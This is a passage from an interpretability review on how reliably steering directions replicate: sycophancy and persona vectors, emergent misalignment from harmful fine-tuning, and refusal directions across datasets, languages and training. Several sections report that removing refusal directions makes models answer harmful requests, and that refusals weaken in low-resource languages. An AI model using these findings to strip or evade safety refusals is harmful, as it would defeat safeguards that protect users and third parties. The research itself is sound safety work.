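The cosine predicts the effect well here partly because of how the flipped-label directions were built. They differ widely in their component along the original direction, and the rest of each is a random mixture with no consistent effect. A role vector comes from other data, and its component perpendicular to the sycophancy direction is far from random. That component contains whatever distinguishes a sceptic from the default persona, which may well reduce agreement by itself.

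The original direction was also far from the only effective one. Its cosine with the gradient of the behaviour score was .154. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so as many as 42 such directions could each have a cosine of .154 with it. Luo and colleagues built artificial directions with chosen cosines to the gradient, and those at .15 had 93% of the original direction's effect. Each of these directions would have a cosine of only about .02 with the original if the part of it perpendicular to the gradient was random.

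So a high cosine with a working direction makes a similar effect likely, at least in this model, but a low cosine doesn't make it unlikely. The effect is a poor guide to the cosine even within the table, since directions with cosines of .49 and .90 differ in effect by only 12 percentage points.

### Whether equal effects are enough

Someone who only wants a less sycophantic model may not care which direction produces it. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this, describing the limitation as "representational, not functional". For that user, an easy-to-make role vector that works as well as a purpose-built one is a success, even if the cosine between them is low.

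The reply holds for the inputs that have been tested. Two directions that produce the same behaviour on those inputs can have different effects on others, and Luo and colleagues show how easily an ordinary test could miss the difference. They took 64 science facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user is right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy and scored each model in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score for correcting users who were wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score on prompts where the user was right, and the drop exceeded the margin set in advance. These results look more like a tendency to contradict the user than a tendency to be accurate. A direction for contradicting people and a direction for accuracy could have identical effects on a test set in which the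 user is always wrong.

Changing the format can affect the result as much as changing the prompts. When people rated the models' free responses, DeepSeek passed both halves of the test, but Qwen did not improve on prompts where the user was wrong, although it had passed both halves under one of the earlier scoring methods.

### Checks that can tell two directions apart

The most useful held-out prompts are those for which the candidate explanations predict different results, such as prompts in which the user is right. Adding more prompts of the kind used for extraction mainly reduces noise.

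Two directions can have the same effect on the target behaviour but different side effects. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether steering made models mention the hint more often only because it made them rely on it more. On MMLU with Gemma-3 12B, the share of answers that followed the hint rose only from 32% to 35%, while the share of those answers that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5%. Accuracy fell by 7 points. If a second vector increased mentions by the same amount but also made the model rely on the hint much more, the two vectors would not be doing the same thing.

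But side effects have to be measured accurately. Kelkar and colleagues first used keywords to score answers to 16 simple factual questions, and the sycophancy direction appeared to reduce accuracy, with 9 correct answers against 12 to 14 for the role vectors. An AI reviewer then reread the responses and found the correct answer in all 16, which eliminated the role vectors' apparent advantage.

Reversing the sign separates the effect of a direction from the effect of disturbing the model. If Δ(v) is the change from adding v and Δ(−v) the change from subtracting it, then

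[Δ(v) − Δ(−v)] / 2

removes whatever both have in common. In Luo and colleagues' main experiment the changes were 4.23 and −3.90, so this half-difference is 4.07 and nearly all of the effect depends on the sign. Random vectors in Qwen 3 32B lowered sycophancy on average with either sign, as a general disturbance would.

Removing one direction and steering with the other tests whether they depend on each other. For a direction u of length 1, the researcher replaces each activation h by h − (h · u)u, then steers with v and compares the result with the same model without steering. Doing this only at the steering layer has little effect when the cosine is low, because it removes only the component v shares with u, which at a cosine of .1 is 1% of v's squared length. Removing u at every later layer as well is more informative, because v may work by causing those layers to write u. If v then loses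 its effect, it works through u; otherwise, it can work in another way. The researcher should also remove v and steer with u, because one direction may depend on the other without the reverse being true, and should repeat the test with a random direction removed as a control.

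## How well persona vectors replicate

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that two persona vectors for the same trait can have a cosine of .99 or of .3, depending on what changed between the extractions. In their comparisons, the choice of judge model hardly mattered, the format of the text mattered a lot, and the vectors rotated a long way during training. They did not measure how repeatable each vector is, so some of the disagreement could be noise. Most other published comparisons also omit this measurement.

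### The standard procedure and its sources of variation

Most work on persona vectors follows the procedure of Chen and colleagues (2025), in which a judge model filters answers with and without a trait before the researcher subtracts their mean activations. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original version, which uses five pairs of system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation). The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 answers.

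Another researcher would word the prompts and choose the questions differently. The 200 answers come from only 20 questions, so a fair split-half test would keep all the answers to one question in the same half. The model samples its answers, so a second run produces different text. The judge then filters the answers, and may leave far fewer on one side if the model rarely shows the trait when prompted to. Nadaf's method, in which the model processes the same fixed reply after each prompt, avoids sampling and judging but still depends on the prompts and questions.

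The choice of layer can matter even more. Izawa and colleagues tracked the directions for six traits through Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The directions changed gradually in early layers, turned sharply where one attention block added its output (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed stable to the end. If one team used layer 18 of Qwen and another used layer 22, their vectors could have a low cosine even if both teams computed them from identical answers.

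### Another judge or another format

Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex and had the model continue sentences about Alex, such as one in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. For each of four traits, the vector extracted with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the one extracted with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a cosine of at least .93, above psychology's .85 cut-off for fair similarity. But both extractions used the same prompts, so any error from the choice of prompts is in both vectors and raises the cosine.

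For the trait "evil", they also tried two other formats, a short dialogue in which Alex gives advice and a story that the model continues. The vectors from description, dialogue and narration had cosines below .5 with one another in both OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. These values are about 30 standard deviations above zero for random directions at width 4,096, but they fall below every cut-off in use. They are also lower than the cosine of .75 between the directions for calm and dependable, two different traits, in *PERSONA*.

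Noise could account for much of this. In OLMo, 72% of the description pairs passed the judge's filter, but only 28% of the narration pairs and 14% of the dialogue pairs. If each format started with 100 pairs, as the standard set does, the dialogue vector came from about 14. The reliability ceiling also depends on how noisy the trait is, so the table below shows two possible ceilings beside the cosines that Moskvoretskii and colleagues give for vectors from different formats and different judges. The first ceiling assumes that two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of .76, the earlier estimate for the noisier behaviours in Llama 2. The second assumes .90.

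| Formats | Cosine | Ceiling, noisier case | Ceiling, steadier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and narration | .48 | .57 | .79 |
| Description and dialogue | .47 | .46 | .69 |
| Narration and dialogue | .43 | .38 | .63 |

The three formats could share almost the same direction in the noisier case, but they clearly differ in the steadier one. Description vectors from neighbouring training checkpoints agree closely even though each checkpoint writes its own answers, which is some evidence for the steadier case. That evidence doesn't cover the choice of questions, which was the same at every checkpoint, or the much smaller set of dialogues. The formats probably do give different directions, but the raw cosines make the difference look larger than it is.

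#### Steering across formats

Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with each vector on all three formats. In OLMo, every vector raised the evil score most on dialogues, by 19 to 26 points out of 100, and least on narration, by 4 to 7. Eight of the nine gains were statistically significant; the exception was the dialogue vector's 3.7-point gain on narration (p = .064). The test material mattered more than the vector, as in Nguyen and colleagues' exchange of hint vectors.

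For the four description-based trait vectors, steering with random directions or directions from shuffled labels had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large. The effects therefore depended on the direction of the added vector, not just its size. But these controls test only steering, and don't show what cosines to expect by chance.

The vectors are less interchangeable in Apertus, where each format responded most strongly to its own vector. On narration, the narration vector had an effect of 21.3 points and the dialogue vector only 5.3. Even in OLMo, the ranking depends on the judge. With GPT-4.1-mini, the narration vector worked better on dialogues than the dialogue vector did, but when DeepSeek filtered and scored the answers, the dialogue vector was clearly the best.

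The comparison also matched the vectors by length rather than by how much they disturbed the output. In OLMo, answers steered with the description vector had an average coherence score of 56, compared with about 71 for the other two, so some of the description vector's effect may come from disturbing the output more.

The steered evil answers also differed in motive, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify. In OLMo, the description vector produced more attacks in response to wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm justified by ideals and very little sadism. In Apertus, however, sadism was more pronounced with the dialogue vector. This difference between the models suggests that a format doesn't bring out a fixed aspect of evil.

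### Another checkpoint of the same model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at 17 checkpoints from OLMo's pretraining. Extraction first worked after 0.22% of training. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of 73 degrees, yet they could still steer the finished chat model. The vectors turned less in Apertus, but its first available checkpoint came later, at 1.4% of training.

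Neighbouring checkpoints agreed closely throughout, so this is a real case of the gradual drift described earlier. Most of the turning came early in the 14 steps from the third checkpoint to the last, which ended up 73 degrees apart. If the vector had turned by the same amount and in the same direction at every step, each cosine between neighbouring checkpoints would have been .996.

The figure of .3 has two possible causes besides a change in how the model represents the trait. Early checkpoints often fail to produce coherent answers that show the trait, so few answers pass the filter and the vector is noisier. The model's coordinates may also shift during training, and the researchers compared the vectors without fitting a map between checkpoints. A complete change of coordinates is unlikely, because the early vectors still steered the final model.

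Nadaf points out that this evidence for persistence is behavioural, since a cosine of .3 does not show that the direction stayed the same. The steering results show that the later model responds to something in the early vector, but by the usual cut-offs the early and later vectors are still different.

### Another sample of examples

The simplest replication would repeat an extraction on fresh examples and report the cosine between the two directions. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, repeated the extraction but did not report the cosine. They used human replies to people seeking emotional support online, which annotators had rated for three components of empathy: emotional reactions such as warmth, interpretations of the person's situation, and explorations, which are questions that invite the person to say more. For each component, they subtracted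 the average last-token activation on 100 replies without it from the average on 100 replies with it. The extraction involved no sampling or judging, so the main source of variation was the choice of replies.

The researchers repeated the extraction at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds, using new replies and new test posts for each. Adding the exploration vector raised the exploration score by .57, .56 and .66 on a scale from 0 to 2. The gains were .32, .43 and .48 for interpretations and .08, .10 and .11 for emotional reactions. Each effect had the same sign across all three seeds, both when the vectors were added and when they were subtracted.

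Ha and colleagues do not report the cosines between vectors from different seeds, and we can't infer them from the steering effects. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, directions with an average cosine of .49 to the original had 85% of its effect, so three empathy vectors that differed this much could easily have had similar steering effects. The measurement is also too noisy to detect moderate changes in the vector. When Ha and colleagues kept one exploration vector and changed only the decoding seed, the gains were .57, .45 and .42, a slightly wider spread than when they re-extracted the vector.

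### Other fine-tuning data

Narrow fine-tuning on harmful advice can make a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a mean-difference direction from each of several models they had fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. According to Nadaf, the cosines between these directions were above .8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from two others trained on different data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. This is the only comparison in this section that shows directions agreeing in both geometry and effect.

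Each direction is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its starting model, and sharing a starting model can by itself make two directions agree. The two directions are a₁ − b and a₂ − b, where a₁ and a₂ are the averages for the fine-tuned models and b is the average for the starting model. If there were no real shift, and the errors in a₁, a₂ and b were independent and equally large, the cosine would still be about .5 because both directions contain −b. The shared starting model is unlikely to explain much of the .8, because the random weight changes in Nadaf's control also had a common starting model and the shifts they caused agreed at only .16.

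Nadaf found an average agreement of .90 among three fine-tunes, with a range of .84 to .94 over 24 layers. This is the best-supported figure for any persona-like direction, because its baseline of .11 came from the same analysis. By psychology's standards, .90 indicates fair similarity and is just short of the .95 needed for equality. Without a reliability ceiling, nobody can tell whether the remaining gap is noise.

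#### The shared base model

Nadaf objects that Soligo and colleagues' models are independent only in their data and training set-up. All of them started from the same released model, so the result shows that training one model in different ways moves it in a similar direction, but it doesn't show that another model would have a matching direction. The same objection applies to Nadaf's own figure of .90.

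The convergence also depends on the kind of data. Nadaf's three fine-tunes all used advice in plain prose: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. In Li, Dai and colleagues' comparison, the agreement disappeared when one of the two datasets was insecure code.

The training method matters too. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code in two ways. Training a small add-on to the weights moved activations towards a misaligned persona direction. Training all the weights on the same data did not, and the cosine with that direction changed sign.

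Repeating the comparison on other base models may be difficult, because many of them don't become misaligned. Nadaf cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds.

The fine-tunes might also share something more general than misalignment, such as a move away from the usual manner of an AI assistant. The persona subspace that Nadaf extracted before any fine-tuning had an average cosine of .565 with a published "assistant" direction. With this overlap removed, keeping the rest of the subspace out of the activations during fine-tuning still prevented misalignment completely, as in the main experiment. The subspace therefore contains more than the assistant direction, at least in this model.

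### Another extraction method

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once, such as a model and its fine-tuned copy. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained one on Qwen2.5-7B and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One feature stood out as specific to the fine-tuning, and steering with it controlled the misalignment. The feature's cosine with persona vectors made by Chen and colleagues' method was .171 for a toxic persona and .175 for a refusal persona. Earlier work had found features with cosines of nearly .4.

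Both values are far below any cut-off, and Kassem and colleagues report neither a chance baseline nor a ceiling. For a single random direction at this model's width of 3,584, .17 would be about ten standard deviations above zero. The best match among 17,920 random features, the number in the dictionary, would be about .07. But if the features were effectively spread over only 670 dimensions, the best match by chance would also be about .17.

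The feature's rank is better evidence of a match than its cosine. Kassem and colleagues had singled out the feature for other reasons, yet it has the highest cosine with the persona directions of any feature in the dictionary. This would be very unlikely if the feature and the directions were unrelated. However, the feature matches the toxic persona no better than the refusal persona, so the match is not specific to toxicity.

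Kassem and colleagues suggest that their feature combines several misaligned behaviours, while the directions found in earlier work were narrower. An equal mix of n perpendicular persona directions would have a cosine of 1/√n with each. A cosine of .4 would require about 6 such directions and .17 about 34, so this can hardly explain the whole difference. The change of method may also contribute. Sadeghi and Becker's probes also had low cosines with mean differences for the same concept, and a crosscoder feature is trained in yet another way.

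Ha and colleagues gave three models short persona prompts, such as "You are a cynical person", and measured how the activations shifted. Only about 3% of the squared length of the average shift lay in the space spanned by the three empathy vectors. This corresponds to a cosine of .17 with the nearest direction in that space, compared with about .03 for a random shift. The average includes personas such as "engineer" that have little to do with empathy, so the low figure doesn't show that the space excludes most of the shift produced by an empathetic or cynical persona.

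### Another model

Researchers can avoid fitting a map between models by comparing the cosines between several traits within each model, as Murphy and Brostow did for word vectors. Ha and colleagues give the figures for their three empathy vectors at layer 15:

| Pair of components | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions and explorations | .08 | .13 | .09 |
| Reactions and interpretations | −.29 | −.32 | −.25 |
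| Explorations and interpretations | −.45 | −.46 | −.53 |

No row varies by more than .08 across the three models, which come from different developers. This agreement could partly reflect the data, because all three models read replies from the same dataset. If replies rich in interpretation tended to contain few questions, every model's interpretation vector would point partly away from its exploration vector, however the model represented empathy.

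Ha and colleagues tested this in Llama by choosing replies so that the groups with and without one component had the same ratings on the other two. The cosine between reactions and interpretations weakened from −.40 to −.12, and between explorations and interpretations from −.41 to −.14. Roughly two thirds of the opposition between these vectors seems to come from the original selection of replies, though the test used only one sample of replies and had no confidence intervals. A pattern that recurs in three models can still come from the dataset they share, so a convincing test would give each model different examples.

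Before matching, the cosine between reactions and interpretations was −.40 in this analysis and −.29 in the main one, for the same model and layer. The replies came from slightly different pools in the two analyses, so the choice of replies can apparently change such a cosine by about .1.

Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors between Llama 3 models. Their results are some evidence that steering vectors agree within a model family, but they do not establish how closely the transferred vectors would match the larger model's own.

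### Results by what changed

Values in the table are cosines unless noted. The topics figure is the cosine equivalent of the subspace overlap that Nadaf measured. No row includes a reliability ceiling.

| What changed | Source | Model and layer | Similarity | Reaches .85? | Chance baseline for the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B, 16 or 20 | .93 or more | Yes | Not reported |
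| Text format | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, 16 | Below .5 | No | Not reported |
| Checkpoint, earliest to final | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B, 16 or 20 | About .3 | No | Not reported |
| Topic | Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, 12–35 | .72 | No | .03 for random subspaces; .43 between persona and style |
| Sample of replies | Ha and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | Not reported; effects keep their sign | Unknown | Not reported |
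| Fine-tuning data | Soligo and colleagues, cited by Nadaf | One base model, all but four layers | Above .8 | Unclear | None in Nadaf's summary |
| Fine-tuning data | Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, 24 layers | .90 | Yes | .11 for random weight changes |
| Extraction method | Kassem and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, middle layer | .17 | No | Not reported |
| Model | Ha and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Mistral, 15 | Cosines between components differ by at most .08 | Does not apply | Not reported |

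## How well refusal directions replicate

Refusal directions replicate very well when a researcher changes only the sampled prompts. They agree less well across datasets and kinds of request, and hardly at all in some languages. Noise can't explain most of the low cosines, but a low cosine doesn't always mean the model has separate mechanisms for refusing.

### One direction, several directions and cones

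In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction mediates refusal. Removing it made their chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the removal and got a similar result. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and the model still refused no harmless ones.

These experiments show that one direction is enough to change the behaviour, but other directions might do the same. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used optimisation to look for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₖ for which every combination

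λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, with no negative λ,

also controls refusal. The combinations form a cone, and the search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested.

Two teams could find working refusal vectors in the same cone, and the cosine between their vectors could be anything from 0 to 1. For example, an equal mix of five perpendicular vectors has a cosine of only .45 with each of them. The search requires the b vectors to be perpendicular, so the cosines of 0 between them are not evidence of five mechanisms. They may act through the same later components, as Cheng and colleagues' optimised refusal vectors did.

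### Different kinds of request

Joad and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether low cosines are noise, because they also measured repeatability. They drew 100 small samples from a pool of nearly 20,000 prompts. Each sample had 32 harmful requests that the model had refused and 32 benign ones that it had answered. The average cosine between these samples' directions and the direction from the whole pool is .96 in the paper's text but .92 in one of its tables. The whole-pool direction contains almost no noise, so the cosine between two small samples' directions should be about the square of that figure, or .85 to .92. A separate split-half test gave .92.

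Repeated samples from a single category agreed even more closely, at .97 to .99. Some of these figures are too high because the samples overlap. The smallest category had only 47 refused prompts, so any two samples of 32 from it share at least 17.

In Gemma-2-9B, cosines between the directions for different categories ranged from −.06 to .92. The highest was between hate speech and help with crimes, so those two directions may be nearly the same. The main safety direction and the one for incomplete requests had a cosine of .13. Dividing by a ceiling of .85 raises this only to .15, so noise cannot explain the difference between them.

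The choice of benign prompts affects these comparisons too. Ten of the eleven directions used the same benign pool, which can make them look more alike. The direction from XSTest, a dataset designed to detect excessive refusal, used its own benign prompts. Its cosines with the directions for the six safety categories ranged from .39 to .72, compared with .51 to .92 among those six.

#### Harmfulness and refusal

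The usual refusal direction contrasts harmful requests that the model refused with benign requests that it answered, so it mixes harmfulness with refusal. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from benign requests alone, contrasting those the model wrongly refused with those it answered. If both directions represented only the act of refusing, they should match, but their cosine was about .10. The directions' split-half agreements were .92 and .77, which would limit the cosine to about .84 even if the underlying directions were identical, so noise in the estimates doesn't explain the low value. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* similarly found that wrongly refused requests lie among the answered ones in activation space.

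The usual refusal direction also replicated better on another dataset. Its versions from the large pool and XSTest had a cosine of .70. For the direction from wrongly refused benign requests, the corresponding cosine was only .15, although its XSTest version came from 23 refused prompts.

#### Unstable effects

Directions from different samples could agree closely and still have different effects. In Gemma-2-9B, removing any single category's direction turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, while removing a direction estimated from all eleven categories together turned 46% on average. In Qwen-7B, removing five such directions, each estimated from a new sample of refused requests, turned between 17% and 64% of refusals into answers, depending on the direction.

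Even within one dataset, WildGuardMix, two directions computed from different sets of requests changed 2% and 76% of Gemma's refusals. This may help explain why removing a safety direction had such a large effect in the experiment described earlier.

#### Questions about the model itself

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared the direction for refusing harmful requests with the direction for refusing questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. The cosine between the two directions was .25 in Gemma-2-9B and .28 in Gemma-2-2B.

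These values could be far off, because each direction came from a linear classifier trained on only ten prompts per group. Even mean differences as clear as those of Joad and colleagues would have a cosine of only about .64 to .78 between samples of ten prompts. The direction also depends on the method. For harmful requests, the classifier's direction and the mean difference had a cosine of .68, although both came from the same prompts. Both classifiers also used the same ten neutral prompts, which tends to raise the cosine between them. Still, .25 is close to the .23 that Joad and colleagues found between the main safety direction and the one for requests that treat the model as a person.

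The steering results are better evidence of a real difference. When Khindkar and Povarova removed sparse-autoencoder features associated with harmful requests, the model refused 55% of those requests, down from 100%, and still refused all questions about itself. Removing the features associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35%, but the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. Each percentage comes from only 10 to 20 prompts.

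They also added the mean-difference direction for harmful requests while the model responded to questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of these questions, but its use of safety phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions, the rate was at most 2.2. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect, so the two directions differ in strength as well as orientation.

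### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared such refusals with safety refusals using 213 matched sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unverifiable, another makes a similar request about a sensitive target, and the other two are answerable versions of these with nearly the same wording. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a copy of each fine-tuned for both kinds of refusal.

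For each kind, they subtracted the average activation on the answerable prompts from the average on the refused ones. At the layer where the two directions agreed best, their cosine was .70 to .79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of .92 to .95 onto the direction halfway between them, and conclude that most of each direction is shared. But these figures follow from the cosine c, because the projection of either unit vector onto the halfway direction is always

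√((1 + c)/2).

Two perpendicular directions would score .71. The earlier formula for two vectors with a common component gives a lower estimate, that the shared part makes up 70–79% of each direction's squared length.

Even this may be slightly high, because they chose the layer with the best agreement. Their significance test randomly swaps the labels "knowledge" and "safety" within each set. This turns both directions into the same mixture, so the two directions should agree almost perfectly. The test can show whether the two kinds of refusal differ, but it doesn't provide a chance baseline for judging whether .70 is more than unrelated directions would give.

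Noise could account for part of the remaining difference. The sample is fairly large, but the matched prompts differ by only a few words, which makes the mean differences small. Probes separated safety refusals from their counterparts with 82–86% accuracy, compared with 95–96% for knowledge refusals, so the safety direction is probably noisier.

Transfer between the probes was also asymmetric, which a cosine cannot show. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. Misplaced cut-offs may explain some of this gap, because a probe's accuracy depends on both its direction and the score at which it switches answers.

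Son and colleagues propose that a model's earlier layers determine that it will refuse, and its last layers determine the reason. The direction shared by the two kinds of refusal favoured general refusal words such as "sorry", while the difference between the kinds separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about available information. This fits a partly shared mechanism better than two independent ones.

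### The dispute over languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and extracted a direction for each language from 128 prompts of each kind. Directions from different languages were nearly parallel. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction made three models answer around 90% or more of harmful requests in the other safety-trained languages. The exception was Yoruba, in which the models answered 57–83% of harmful requests even with no direction removed, and adding a refusal direction only partly restored refusals.

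Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, applied the same procedure to Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir in Qwen2.5-14B. Only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts | Alignment with English at layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
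| English | 5% | – | .356 | – |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | .169 | Close |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | .065 | Nearly perpendicular |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | .046 | −.01 |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues limited their claim to languages in which the models reliably refuse. Belarusian nearly meets that condition and fits the claim. Ivanova's other two languages resemble Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the earlier study. Testing more languages therefore showed the limits of the claim, but not why the directions differ.

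#### Layer choice

The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English direction around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. Comparing every language at layer 30 therefore made the directions look less alike than they are. But each peak is the highest value across many layers and five token positions, so its chance baseline has to be the highest value that chance would produce across the same layers and positions. Ivanova does not report testing whether a Bashkir direction from the later layers controls refusal.

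#### Noise

Ivanova suggests that the Bashkir and Tajik directions may be too weak or noisy to work. The separation scores in the table allow a rough check. They are silhouette scores, which compare each activation's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. If both groups are equally spread out, a score of S implies a signal-to-noise ratio of about

1/(1 − S)² − 1,

which is .10 for Bashkir. With 128 prompts per group, two separate samples would then agree at about .93. The procedure discards harmful prompts that the model is inclined to answer, so the Bashkir sample may have been smaller. Even with only ten harmful prompts left, the agreement would be about .65. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to have reduced a high cosine to −.01.

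*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar result. At layer 16, the cosines between the English refusal direction and those for other languages were generally near zero or negative, except for Swahili in a Llama model. Yet within each language, the directions from literal translations and from culturally adapted prompts had cosines of .95 to .996 with each other. Both sets of prompts contain the same requests, so the directions share some errors, and the true repeatability is probably lower.

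The Bashkir direction may be repeatable but represent something other than refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, so they also differ in topic and style. Removing a refusal direction should make a model answer more harmful requests, but removing the Bashkir direction lowered the share answered in Bashkir from 88% to 72%.

#### Safety training

The English refusal direction also works in Bashkir. Adding it cut the share of harmful requests answered from 88% to 41%, and removing it raised the share to 98%. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir, but harmful Bashkir requests apparently don't activate the direction strongly enough. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) similarly found that a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages still detected harmful requests in lower-resource ones, though the activations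 didn't extend as far along it. Adding that direction could restore refusals.

The disagreement thus seems to come mainly from whether the model has learned to refuse in a given language, and secondarily from the choice of layer. Ivanova's data cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of the amount of text available, because the model refuses least in the languages with the least text. A direct test would be to train the model to refuse in Bashkir and then extract the direction again.

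### Fine-tuned copies

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked refusal directions in three models during instruction fine-tuning. The directions drifted in all three, fastest early in training and strongly in the deepest layers. The paper measures drift with the absolute value of the cosine, so a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged. As with persona vectors, some of the drift could come from changes in the model's coordinates.

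*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares refusal directions between base models and their post-trained versions, and between post-training methods, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. It also reports bootstrap cosines, which compare directions computed from repeated resamplings of one dataset. Because the resamples overlap, two such directions would have a cosine of about .5 even if the mean difference were pure noise.

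### Refusal directions compared with persona vectors

The table shows what researchers varied and how well each kind of direction replicated. Values are cosines, except Nadaf's figure for topics, which is the equivalent of a subspace overlap.

| What varied | Persona vectors | Refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of examples | Ha and colleagues: effects kept their sign, no cosine | Joad and colleagues: .85–.92 with 32 prompts per group; Varshney: .98–.99 with 128 |
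| Text format or dataset | Moskvoretskii and colleagues: .43–.48 between formats | Joad and colleagues: .70 between datasets |
| Topic or category | Nadaf: .72 between topics | Joad and colleagues: −.06 to .92 between categories |
| Language | No figure | Wang and colleagues: high where models refuse; Ivanova: −.01 for Bashkir |
| Training | Moskvoretskii and colleagues: about .3 from earliest to final checkpoint; Nadaf: .84–.94 between fine-tunes | *Anchoring Refusal Direction*: marked drift, strongest in deep layers |
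| Extraction method | Kassem and colleagues: .17 | Cheng and colleagues: .10–.42; Khindkar and Povarova: .68 |

Refusal directions seem to replicate better across datasets than persona vectors do across formats, but the sample sizes make this comparison unfair. One of the persona vectors probably came from about 14 pairs of answers, while the XSTest refusal direction came from 161 refused and 194 answered prompts. Dividing by the ceilings gives about .7 for refusal and anywhere from .6 to 1 for the persona vectors, so the apparent advantage could be entirely due to noise. Changing a text's format may also be a harder test than changing the dataset.

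Refusal directions also look more repeatable because researchers compute them from fixed prompts, without sampling or judging answers, and often take the harmful and harmless prompts from datasets with different styles.

The chance baselines differ too. Nadaf's comparison of fine-tunes includes a baseline from random weight changes, but most of the refusal comparisons have no equivalent. Random directions would be too easy a baseline to beat, because even vectors for different concepts can exceed it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports cosines of −.18 and −.28 between a persona vector and the refusal direction in two models, while the cosines with a random direction stayed below .05 in absolute value.

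## Setting a threshold and reaching a verdict

Most published comparisons of persona vectors and refusal directions report only a cosine similarity. To decide whether two directions are the same, a researcher also has to state how similar they must be and show that the data rule out a lower similarity. Equivalence testing, which is standard in drug trials and familiar in psychology, is a method for doing this.

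### Why testing against zero doesn't help

The usual significance test measures how surprising the observed cosine would be if the true cosine were zero. A small p-value shows that the directions have something in common, but with several thousand dimensions, directions for two different traits will often produce one too.

Testing for a difference has the opposite fault, because a small sample may not reveal a difference that exists. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, checked 108 articles in a psychology journal that used the words "no effect" and found that almost all relied on a nonsignificant result.

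A difference can also be real but too small to matter. Varshney quantized a model to 4 bits and re-extracted its refusal direction, which had a cosine of .965 with the original. This was lower than the split-half agreement within the 4-bit model, which was .980 with a standard deviation of .005 across splits, so the direction had probably rotated. For many purposes .965 would still be close enough. At 8 bits Varshney detected no rotation, but the method could not have detected a drop in cosine smaller than about .010. Varshney therefore recommends writing "no detected movement" instead of "preservation" unless the researcher has run an equivalence test.

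### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the directions are too different, and the data have to show otherwise. Let c be the cosine that the two directions would have without estimation error. The researcher chooses a margin m, the value that c must exceed for the directions to count as the same, and tests

H₀: c ≤ m against H₁: c > m.

This means computing a 90% interval for c and checking that its lower end is above m. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so the chance of wrongly declaring two directions the same is at most about 5%. Lakens describes a version with two limits, for effects that could be too large in either direction, but c needs only the lower limit because it cannot exceed 1. The European drug regulator, EMA, has used a stricter 95% interval for trials that test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an old one.

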